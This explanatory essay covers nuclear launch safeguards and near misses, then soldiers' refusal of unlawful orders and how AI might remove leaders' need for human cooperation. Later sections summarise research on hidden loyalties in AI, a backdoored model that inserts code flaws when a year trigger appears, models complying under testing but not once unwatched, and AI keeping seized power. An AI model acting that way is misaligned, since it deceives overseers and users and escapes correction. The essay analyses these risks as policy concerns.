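American presidents have differed in how far they let commanders use nuclear weapons without a direct order. In the 1950s the United States had poor communications with its forces and almost no early warning, so President Eisenhower authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if a major attack came and they could not reach him in time. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces how later administrations withdrew these permissions. In January 1961 President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Until 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic full strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Better warning and communications made it easier to withdraw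 such powers, and the last advance permission seems to have ended in 1992.

Permissive action links, which date from the early 1960s, are coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code held elsewhere. Some officers feared that codes would delay a launch. Bruce Blair, who had served in a Minuteman missile crew, later wrote that the Air Force had set the missiles' launch codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that no crew would lack the code. The Air Force denied this to Congress. If Blair was right, the codes satisfied the military's critics but gave no protection against an unauthorized launch by a missile crew during those years.

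Protection against accidents requires less sacrifice. American designers must keep the chance of a premature nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in a credible accident such as a plane crash. One method pairs a strong switch, which opens only to a unique pattern of electrical pulses, with a weak part that the weapon needs to work. A fire destroys the weak part before the switch fails, which disables the weapon.

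### An American launch order, step by step

Suppose that satellites report missiles rising from Russia. Knight-Boyle's account of what would follow draws on interviews with former officials, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground radars may pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch. Officers compare the two because a fault that fools an infrared sensor is unlikely to fool a radar as well.
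2. Teams at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, and at Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, judge how confident they are that the attack is real. They bring in more senior people and, if necessary, the president.
3. Advisers take the president through a set of prepared strikes, which one former military aide likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu". He can choose one, ask for another, or wait for the missiles to land.
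4. If he orders a strike, he reads out a code from a card known as the biscuit, which proves who he is. A command centre then sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons.
5. The crews compare part of the message with codes in their own safes, then launch. Land-based missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives, and submarines need about 15. Nobody can recall a missile in flight.

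A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide how to respond.

Coded locks apply at steps 4 and 5, because the crews do not have the codes that enable a launch until they receive them in the message. The two-person rule applies long before anyone gives an order. Whenever somebody has access to a nuclear weapon, at least two people must be present, each screened for reliability and able to recognise if the other does something wrong. The rule also applies at launch, and Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule* that the launch switches for the old Titan II missile were too far apart for one person to turn both keys.

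The crews of today's land-based missiles also vote. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys. One crew therefore cannot start a war by itself, and the squadron can still retaliate if an enemy destroys three of its control centres. But the rule also makes refusal much less effective, because four of the five crews must refuse to stop a launch. If each crew were as likely to refuse as to obey, and they decided independently, the missiles would still launch 81% of the time.

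### Whom the locks are meant to stop

These procedures confirm that an order comes from the president, but they don't check whether it is sensible. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to refusal. The crews underground cannot judge the order because the message does not tell them why the president wants a strike.

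The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons partly for historical reasons. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive to drop the atomic bomb on Japan, and President Truman took control of further use only in August 1945. Sole presidential authority was therefore a check on generals. Dumbacher observes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War* that past reforms aimed to guard against rogue commanders and mistakes, while reformers now worry about an unwise first strike by a president.

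Two of the former officials Knight-Boyle interviewed, Robert Kehler and Greg Weaver, doubt that a president could start a nuclear war on a whim. Kehler once led Strategic Command, and Weaver worked on nuclear plans for the Joint Staff. If no missiles were on the way, officers would have time to question the president, summon his advisers and refuse a plainly illegal order. But if a president behaves erratically during a war, Weaver says, "you don't have much protection". A strike is easier to justify legally in wartime. In Weaver's example, killing seven million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it would demonstrably save 170 million Americans. Officials have occasionally tried to place themselves between a president and the launch system, but without clear legal authority to stop him.

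The best defence of sole authority is that no committee could meet while missiles are in the air. This is persuasive for a large surprise attack, but a first strike has no such deadline. The argument is also weaker than it seems for retaliation, because American forces could survive an attack and respond later, as Dumbacher points out. Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit a president's power to strike first, but she thinks they are unlikely to pass.

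Russia may have one more check. Its president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each have a briefcase linked to the command system, and outside analysts disagree about whether a second person must take part in a launch order. The president appoints the other two, so requiring a second person might not restrain him much. In the 1980s the Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, in case an American strike killed its leaders. If nuclear bombs were exploding and nobody could reach the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the missiles. Perimeter made retaliation more certain by relying on fewer people, which also left fewer people to stop a mistake.

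In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. For decades, the main safeguard was the time a launch would take, because China stored most warheads apart from their missiles. It could accept this delay because it had promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon now reports that China is preparing part of its force to launch on warning of an attack. This would strengthen deterrence but leave the chairman only a few minutes to decide, the same as an American president.

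### Five close calls

Some states have also let commanders far from the capital hold usable weapons. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that delegating the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis endangers stability. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make one of them, B-59, surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but the crew apparently never received it. The submarine was dangerously hot, and the crew did not know whether war had begun.

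Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard B-59, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky calmed down after talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and B-59 surfaced. Communication had failed, and as far as anyone has shown, no coded lock would have stopped the crew from firing. The check that worked seems to have been the presence of another senior officer, which was partly luck, because Arkhipov could have sailed in one of the other three submarines. The popular version, in which three officers voted and Arkhipov alone said no, goes beyond what Orlov described, and other veterans have questioned Orlov's account. Arkhipov himself said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it.

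On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulation got into the live warning display and caused a false alarm. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to declassified records collected by the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. The separation between test data and real data had failed, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no launches.

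The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a famous story about the same alarm from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. In Gates's account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was a minute from waking Carter when his assistant, William Odom, rang to say that other systems showed nothing. But Gates gives the number of missiles as 2,200, so he may have misremembered or combined two of several alarms. A month earlier, Odom had taken a call at four in the morning about a missile supposedly launched off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

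The November alarm also remains partly unexplained. Newspapers reported somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later said investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. The Government Accountability Office had warned the Air Force about NORAD's computers. The Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the alarm.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused another false alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to other headquarters to test the line, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so the messages reported two missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but the missile sensors again showed nothing, and commanders called off the alert. This time NORAD did not launch fighters, which suggests that it had learned from the earlier false alarm.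 Engineers then changed the software to recognise the error if it happened again. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, the change did not immediately work when the error returned on 6 June.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter to expect more false alerts but said that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. They did in 1979 and 1980, but it is disputed whether they would have done so during a crisis. Odom argued in a late 1979 memorandum that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify launching missiles on their evidence (National Security Archive, 2019).

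The Soviet Union had a similar alarm at a worse time. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he thought nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles and because ground radars had found nothing. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines. Admirers say Petrov prevented a nuclear war, but Russia later maintained that its leaders would never have launched on satellite evidence alone. The sensor readings and his report are well established, but nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

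Six weeks later, Soviet air forces responded to a NATO exercise, Able Archer, by preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, an American general in Europe, decided not to raise his own side's alert level. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) includes a response in which the CIA acknowledged that "serious escalatory consequences" were possible.

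On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a B-52. The missiles were due for retirement, and their warheads should have been removed. Several people had a duty to check them, but each relied on somebody earlier, and a member of the aircraft's crew inspected only the missiles under the other wing, which carried no nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana the next day. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that the warheads were missing from storage. The weapons' safety devices held, and a nuclear explosion was extremely unlikely. The Air Force stressed that the public had been in no danger, while critics stressed that several inspections meant to be independent were not. Both were right, because the safety devices guard against detonation but do not stop people from losing track of a weapon.

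### Careful people or accident-prone systems

Sagan had used earlier cases of this kind in a long debate with Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, which they published as a book in 1995. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make states careful, because leaders can easily see that a nuclear war would be a disaster. He also thought that a gradual spread of the weapons might make the world more peaceful. Sagan replied that military organisations, rather than leaders, look after the weapons, and that these organisations follow routines, protect their reputations and sometimes hide their mistakes.

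Researchers disagree about whether any organisation can run dangerous technology safely for decades. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can understand and stop it. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

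Sagan's best example is from 1968, when the Air Force kept a B-52 with nuclear bombs circling over the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. On 21 January the aircraft caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles away. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, much as they would have in a Soviet attack, so a bomber meant to prevent false alarms could have caused one.

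Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous work with remarkably few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In these high-reliability organisations, leaders put safety ahead of output, and equipment and people back each other up. Staff practise constantly, report small errors and learn from them. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing if something looks wrong. La Porte described what a few unusual organisations did and how much effort it took, but he did not promise that every organisation could work like this.

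Nuclear command has some of these features, including backup sensors, screened staff and constant drills. But nobody has ever made a real launch decision under attack, so nuclear crews can't learn from practice the way a carrier crew learns from thousands of real landings. Warning crews do get real experience from false alarms, but they have not always used it well. In October 1962 a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile coming from Cuba because operators were running a test tape. Test data caused another false alarm in 1979. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote afterward that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

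Waltz's strongest reply is that none of Sagan's stories ends in a nuclear explosion. Officers doubted the alarms because a sudden, unprovoked attack made no sense, and they checked because the consequences of a mistake were so obvious. Decades without the worst accident should count against a theory that predicts accidents. Sagan answers that the outcome depended on circumstances nobody had arranged. The Archive's 2012 account sets out his point that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if Soviet missile tests had taken place at the same time, or if relations had been tenser. Blair adds that once American plans included launching under attack, officers had less time to wait for proof.

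Waltz seems right that fear makes people hesitate, and several people in these incidents did. But fear doesn't stop a chip from failing, and it can make a captain more likely to fire if he believes war has already begun. In the near misses, organisations kept producing false evidence of war, and people mostly had enough time and calm to disbelieve it.

### What 77 years without nuclear war can prove

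The absence of nuclear war is real evidence, and it is possible to say roughly how much. Suppose that war has the same chance, *p*, of beginning in every year, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of 77 years without war is then (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. A common convention is to reject a value of *p* if it would make so peaceful a record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the solution to this equation:

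(1 − *p*)⁷⁷ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 3.8%

At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of nuclear war of up to about 3.8%. If the risk were that high and stayed there, the chance of a nuclear war within the next 50 years would be 1 − 0.962⁵⁰, or about 86%.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
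| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 99.5% |

A risk of 0.1% a year fits the record much better than one of 3.8%, so this does not mean that there is an 86% chance of war. But the record cannot rule out the higher figure, and it would have to do so to show that the checks work. It does rule out a risk as high as 10% a year, which some people might have guessed in 1962.

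Forecasting from the record also requires an assumption about how plausible each level of risk was beforehand. Someone who started by treating every yearly risk from zero to 100% as equally plausible would now put the chance of war in the next 50 years at 39%. That starting assumption is very pessimistic. Someone who already trusted deterrence would get a much lower number, and 77 years is too short a record to settle the disagreement.

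The calculation also assumes a constant risk, although October 1962 was surely more dangerous than October 1995. If the risk varied, the record gives a rough upper bound only on its average over the whole period, not on the risk in a future with more nuclear states, faster missiles or worse leaders. The years are also not really independent, since a frightening crisis can make governments more careful for a while. Deterrence, cautious leaders, good locks on the weapons and luck all contributed to the record, and a count of peaceful years cannot show how much each one mattered.

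Near misses might help in estimating the risk of nuclear war, because there have been enough of them to count. If the world had been through ten serious false alarms, each with a 1% chance of causing war, the total risk would have been close to 10%, but the 1% is a guess. The Hudson Institute cautions that past incidents are not always easy to interpret. One analyst can see an alarm as a narrow escape while another sees it as a successful test of the safeguards.

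The record is also hard to interpret because nobody would be here to observe it if a nuclear war had killed everyone. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in 2010. If half of all nuclear wars would leave no survivors, correcting for our survival raises the highest annual risk compatible with the record from 3.8% to about 7.4%. If every nuclear war would kill everyone, a peaceful past would place no limit on the risk. In practice, most nuclear wars would probably leave many people alive, so the correction should be small. Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas, argue that no correction is needed.

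### Why AI is harder to keep under lock

Nuclear safeguards protect well against a thief or a rogue officer, moderately well against false alarms, and poorly against misuse by a president. The same pattern would be worrying for AI, because governments themselves may misuse it. Even the protection against thieves depends on features of bombs that AI models lack.

Nine governments own nuclear weapons, and each can count its own, but thousands of companies, universities and private individuals already hold copies of open-weight AI models. The owner of a stolen warhead will eventually notice that it is gone. In 2007 the US Air Force lost track of several warheads and noticed after 36 hours. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the owner has no missing item to notice. Encryption can protect a stored model, much as a permissive action link protects a bomb, but the computers that run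 the model have to decrypt it, and the people who administer those computers may then be able to copy it.

An equally important difference is that AI is in constant use. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so it is practical to require two people, two keys and a coded message every time. If an AI model handles a billion requests a day and a safeguard fails once in a million requests, it fails a thousand times a day. Military use is heavy too. Singer reports in AI Frontiers that American forces, which used AI to analyse targets, struck more than 10,000 of them in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. That is about one every four minutes, which is too fast for a procedure as deliberate as a nuclear launch.

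Frequent use also helps developers, because they see many small failures and can learn from them, as aircraft carrier crews do and nuclear commanders cannot. Civilian companies seldom need their systems to work "always". Anthropic kept two models offline for more than two weeks in June 2026 without exposing the United States to attack. A developer can therefore give "never" much more priority than a nuclear command can, at least until armies or power grids come to depend on its models.

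But AI developers are civilian companies, and no law requires most of them to have a similar two-person rule. A company can adopt one voluntarily, so that no single engineer can copy a model or switch off its monitoring. This would guard against thieves and disgruntled employees, but it would do little to stop a chief executive who can order both engineers to comply, or a president who can order the chief executive, unless someone whose cooperation they need is willing to refuse.

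## Soldiers and officials who refuse orders

A ruler who wants to abuse power on a large scale needs many people to help. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people and ran roughly 180,000 informants to watch a population of some 16 million. People had to read the letters, keep the files and make the arrests, and each of them could in principle have refused. Anyone who trusts the chain of command to stop a criminal leader is relying on enough of these people to refuse.

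### The duty to disobey

In most armed forces, soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones, which any reasonable person would recognise as criminal. In a well-known Israeli case, border police enforcing a curfew on 29 October 1956 shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers from Kafr Qasim, who were coming home from work and did not know about the curfew. Officers in neighbouring villages had similar orders but let latecomers through. A military court convicted eight of the policemen in 1958, but all eight were free by 1960. In its judgment, the court compared a manifestly unlawful order to one with a black flag flying over it.

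American military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one and turns out to be wrong can face a court martial. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to shoot prisoners. But a seizure of power can consist mostly of orders that look routine, such as an order to guard a building when the purpose is to keep legislators out of it.

People who doubt an order often ask for it in writing, carry it out slowly, leak it to a journalist or resign rather than refuse it. Delay is the safest of these for the person doing it, and it can be enough if a court or parliament is about to act. Resigning makes the objection public but leaves the job open for somebody more obedient.

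A soldier who refuses an order alone may go to prison while somebody else carries it out, but if most of the regiment refuses, punishing them all is hardly practical. Each soldier's choice therefore depends on a guess about everyone else's. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out a simple model of this in 1978, and it applies well to an army. Suppose there are ten battalion commanders. One will refuse regardless of the others, another will refuse once one colleague has, another needs two colleagues, and so on up to an officer who needs nine. All ten end up refusing, because each refusal triggers the next. If the officer who needed one colleague is replaced by somebody who needs two, someone surveying the commanders could hardly distinguish the new army from the old one, but only the first commander refuses and the other nine carry out the order.

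A leader who expects disobedience has good reason to keep soldiers from finding out what their colleagues think. Public reminders of the duty to refuse help soldiers find this out. In November 2025, six members of Congress who had served in the armed forces or intelligence agencies released a video telling troops they could refuse illegal orders. President Trump called it seditious.

### Moscow, Beijing and Seoul

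On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken power, and they held President Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so it had formal command of nearly all the country's soldiers, police and security troops. It sent tanks into Moscow but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank and denounced the coup. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, and a few tank crews changed sides.

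The plotters planned to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August. According to the officers' later accounts, the commanders of the airborne and interior troops consulted each other and found that neither wanted to go ahead. Members of Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, also balked. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day. The officers may have exaggerated their reluctance, since they had reason to do so afterwards. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, had helped to prepare the coup, and Yeltsin later made him defence minister. He seems to have waited to see who would win, as the model predicts many officers will.

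General Xu Qinxian's refusal to lead troops into Beijing took courage but achieved little. In May 1989 he commanded the 38th Group Army, based near the city, where students had occupied Tiananmen Square. His superiors gave him an oral order to bring in about 15,000 troops to enforce martial law. He refused because he thought the problem needed a political solution. His superiors replaced him, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The 38th Group Army went in without him, and on the night of 3 June its soldiers fired on crowds in western Beijing. Estimates of the total death toll from the crackdown range from a few hundred to several thousand.

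Xu refused more than two weeks before the massacre, which gave his superiors plenty of time to replace him, and the public did not know about his refusal. Chinese leaders also brought in units from several regions, so they didn't depend on any one general. In Moscow, several commanders held back on the same night, and they could obey Yeltsin, an elected leader, instead of the plotters.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, testified that Yoon told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he did not obey. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he had told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. 190 lawmakers got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted at about 1 a.m. to end martial law. Yoon lifted it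 before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote partly to citizens' resistance and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

The Korean soldiers only had to carry out their orders slowly for two and a half hours and did not need to mutiny, because parliament was about to meet and had the legal power to end martial law. Refusal by soldiers and action by other institutions reinforce each other in this way. In a country that has lost its independent institutions, soldiers would have to do far more to have the same effect.

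### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior American officials have tried to restrain presidents. In August 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger worried about Nixon's state of mind and reportedly told the military to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. No written version of this instruction has turned up, and historians rely largely on Schlesinger's later account. Nixon resigned without giving such an order, so nobody knows whether the officers would have checked with Schlesinger first, which the law did not require them to do for a nuclear order.

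General Mark Milley used several of the softer methods. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he was the president's chief military adviser but commanded no troops. In June 2020 he and Defense Secretary Mark Esper argued against Trump's wish to use active-duty soldiers against protesters. Milley also drafted a resignation letter but decided to stay. On 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol, he telephoned his Chinese counterpart and met the officers who would handle a nuclear launch order. *Peril*, by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reports that he told these officers to involve him before they did anything. Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that he had only gone over the existing procedure and had not put himself in the chain of command.

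Critics accused Milley of undermining civilian control of the military, and the objection is serious even for people who share his view of Trump. An officer who can quietly delay a reckless president's orders can also delay a sensible president's, and voters cannot remove that officer. His defenders reply that making sure everyone follows the procedure is part of an adviser's job. Both officials relied on their personal standing and on subordinates who trusted them, and a president who expects resistance can appoint different people.

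### What American troops say they would do

Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 818 active-duty American troops in June 2025. About four in five recognised a duty to disobey unlawful orders. 9% said they would obey any order, another 9% did not know, and 2% declined to comment. Asked for examples of orders they would have to disobey, 26% mentioned harming civilians.

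These results are encouraging, since a president could not count on automatic obedience. But respondents had time to think and no commander in front of them, and they may well disagree about which orders are unlawful. A president could also choose which soldiers to use. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, and 9% of them is nearly 120,000. A president who could identify even a small part of that group and put them in the right units would have enough soldiers for a coup in the capital, though probably not enough to govern a country that resisted.

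### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

All of these cases depended on leaders needing people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could weaken that dependence. Even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants, but AI systems that do those jobs might not refuse orders. The report is about future systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, hacking and weapons development. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt a coup with such systems, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

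They describe three ways in which a small group could use AI to take power:

- A leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey him personally.
- Somebody trains a hidden loyalty into an AI system that others then rely on.
- A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outplan or disable everyone else.

Suppose a secret police force wants to read one page a day about each of 16 million people. If each analyst reads 200 pages a day, it needs 80,000 analysts. A language model doing the same reading would process about eight billion tokens (fragments of words) a day, which would cost $8,000 at an assumed price of a dollar per million tokens. The model would make mistakes, but a government that wants to frighten people may not care much about wrongly suspecting some of them. In Seoul, Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that he had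 been unwilling to help track down politicians on an arrest list, whereas software built to obey the president would have helped.

Physical force is harder to automate. No army can yet replace its infantry with machines, and somebody has to maintain the drones, guard the data centres and keep the electricity on. For now, this dependence on human staff is the best objection to the argument. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the dependence protects a country less well against a quick seizure of power than against years of misrule. If AI did the planning, surveillance and communications, a leader could be much choosier about the few soldiers he still needed.

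Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a hidden loyalty is technically plausible. They trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The trigger was crude and the experiment was small, and planting a secret loyalty in a major product would mean deceiving colleagues, auditors and customers for months. This would be easier if AI systems did most of the work of training their successors, because fewer people would see how those successors were trained.

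Exclusive access to the best AI system matters only if that system is far ahead of the rest. If the gap is only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, courts, state governments, rival companies and foreign countries would soon have similar tools. This is a serious objection, but a coup can succeed or fail in much less time than that. The 1991 Soviet coup collapsed in three days. These other groups would also need to know that they were under attack, and to have authority over enough soldiers or computers to respond.

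Slow adoption may give more protection, because it gives armies time to write rules for AI before they trust it with important work. But the American armed forces have moved quite quickly. They began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024, and two years later it supported operations in the war with Iran. Claude mostly helped human staff and was far from replacing them, but departments can gradually cut staff who might refuse orders without ever deciding to give up that safeguard.

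A coup of this kind could also lead to a loss of control. A reader argued in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* that a plotter would have to trust AI systems in order to take power and could not easily have people supervise them. If the systems had aims of their own, they could then keep the power for themselves.

### Rules, audits and AI that follows the law

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI and buy it for critical work from several independent suppliers. These proposals are sensible, but wider access to a model that is very good at hacking gives more private actors a chance to misuse it, even though it also protects against a coup. Buying from several suppliers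 is a safeguard only if their systems would not all obey the same bad order.

Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars propose building AI agents that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent AI henchmen, meaning agents that are loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. Under the proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. An AI agent working for a government would have to refuse to delete evidence or illegally intercept a judge's calls, much as a human official should. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will refuse such orders before entrusting them with power.

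AI agents trained to refuse certain orders could solve the coordination problem that defeats human refusers, who have to guess whether others will refuse too. Ten thousand copies of one model would not have to guess, because they would all tend to respond in the same way. But if somebody found a way around the model's training, all the copies might obey, whereas an army of people would include some stubborn people who might still refuse.

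An AI that refuses orders will sometimes be wrong, and because criminal orders are rare, its mistaken refusals could far outnumber its correct ones. Suppose an army's AI agents receive a million orders a month, of which ten are plainly criminal. If the agents refuse 99% of the criminal orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones, they will refuse about ten criminal orders and 1,000 lawful ones. Commanders would soon learn to treat a refusal as a fault and override it. If the agents refused only the most blatant crimes, and wrongly refused one lawful order in a million, they would make about one mistake for every ten correct refusals. Commanders could tolerate that, but the agents would miss a coup made up of routine-looking steps.

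Somebody also has to decide what counts as illegal. If AI agents follow the government's own lawyers, a president can replace those lawyers. In August 2002 the US Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding prisoners would not break the law against torture, and it withdrew its main legal reasoning only in 2004. An AI agent that accepted this advice would have cooperated for those two years. Courts are more independent but usually rule long after the event. If the AI company decides, unelected engineers gain a say in how a government uses its powers. As a compromise, the agent could pause and refer a doubtful order to a judge or inspector outside the chain of command, but this would work only if that person could answer in time.

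Training may also fail to make an AI's obedience to law last. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns that a model might comply while it is being tested and break the law once supervision weakens. She finds the legal side of the proposal workable, since the law already recognises bodies that have duties without being full legal persons.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

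In 2026, the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought over a modest version of these questions. Anthropic's terms for military users had banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's decision, from the start. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, accepted these terms for some time. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

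That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs the negotiations from emails and sworn statements. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

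Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

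Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that no military contractor could do business with the company.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the armed forces would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which Anthropic could alter or disable during an operation. He also said that the company had wanted a role in approving operations. In a later court statement, he said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to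 one of its limits. If they proposed this, Michael had a good reason to object, because waiting for the company's answer could delay an urgent mission.

The court records don't support the fear of sabotage. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, change a model once it was installed or shut it down. Its two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

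Anthropic sued under two different laws and got two different answers.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the company's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Was this retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

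In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government. In Washington, a D.C. Circuit majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product by training it not to do certain things, even with good intentions, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. For the majority, the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

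In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

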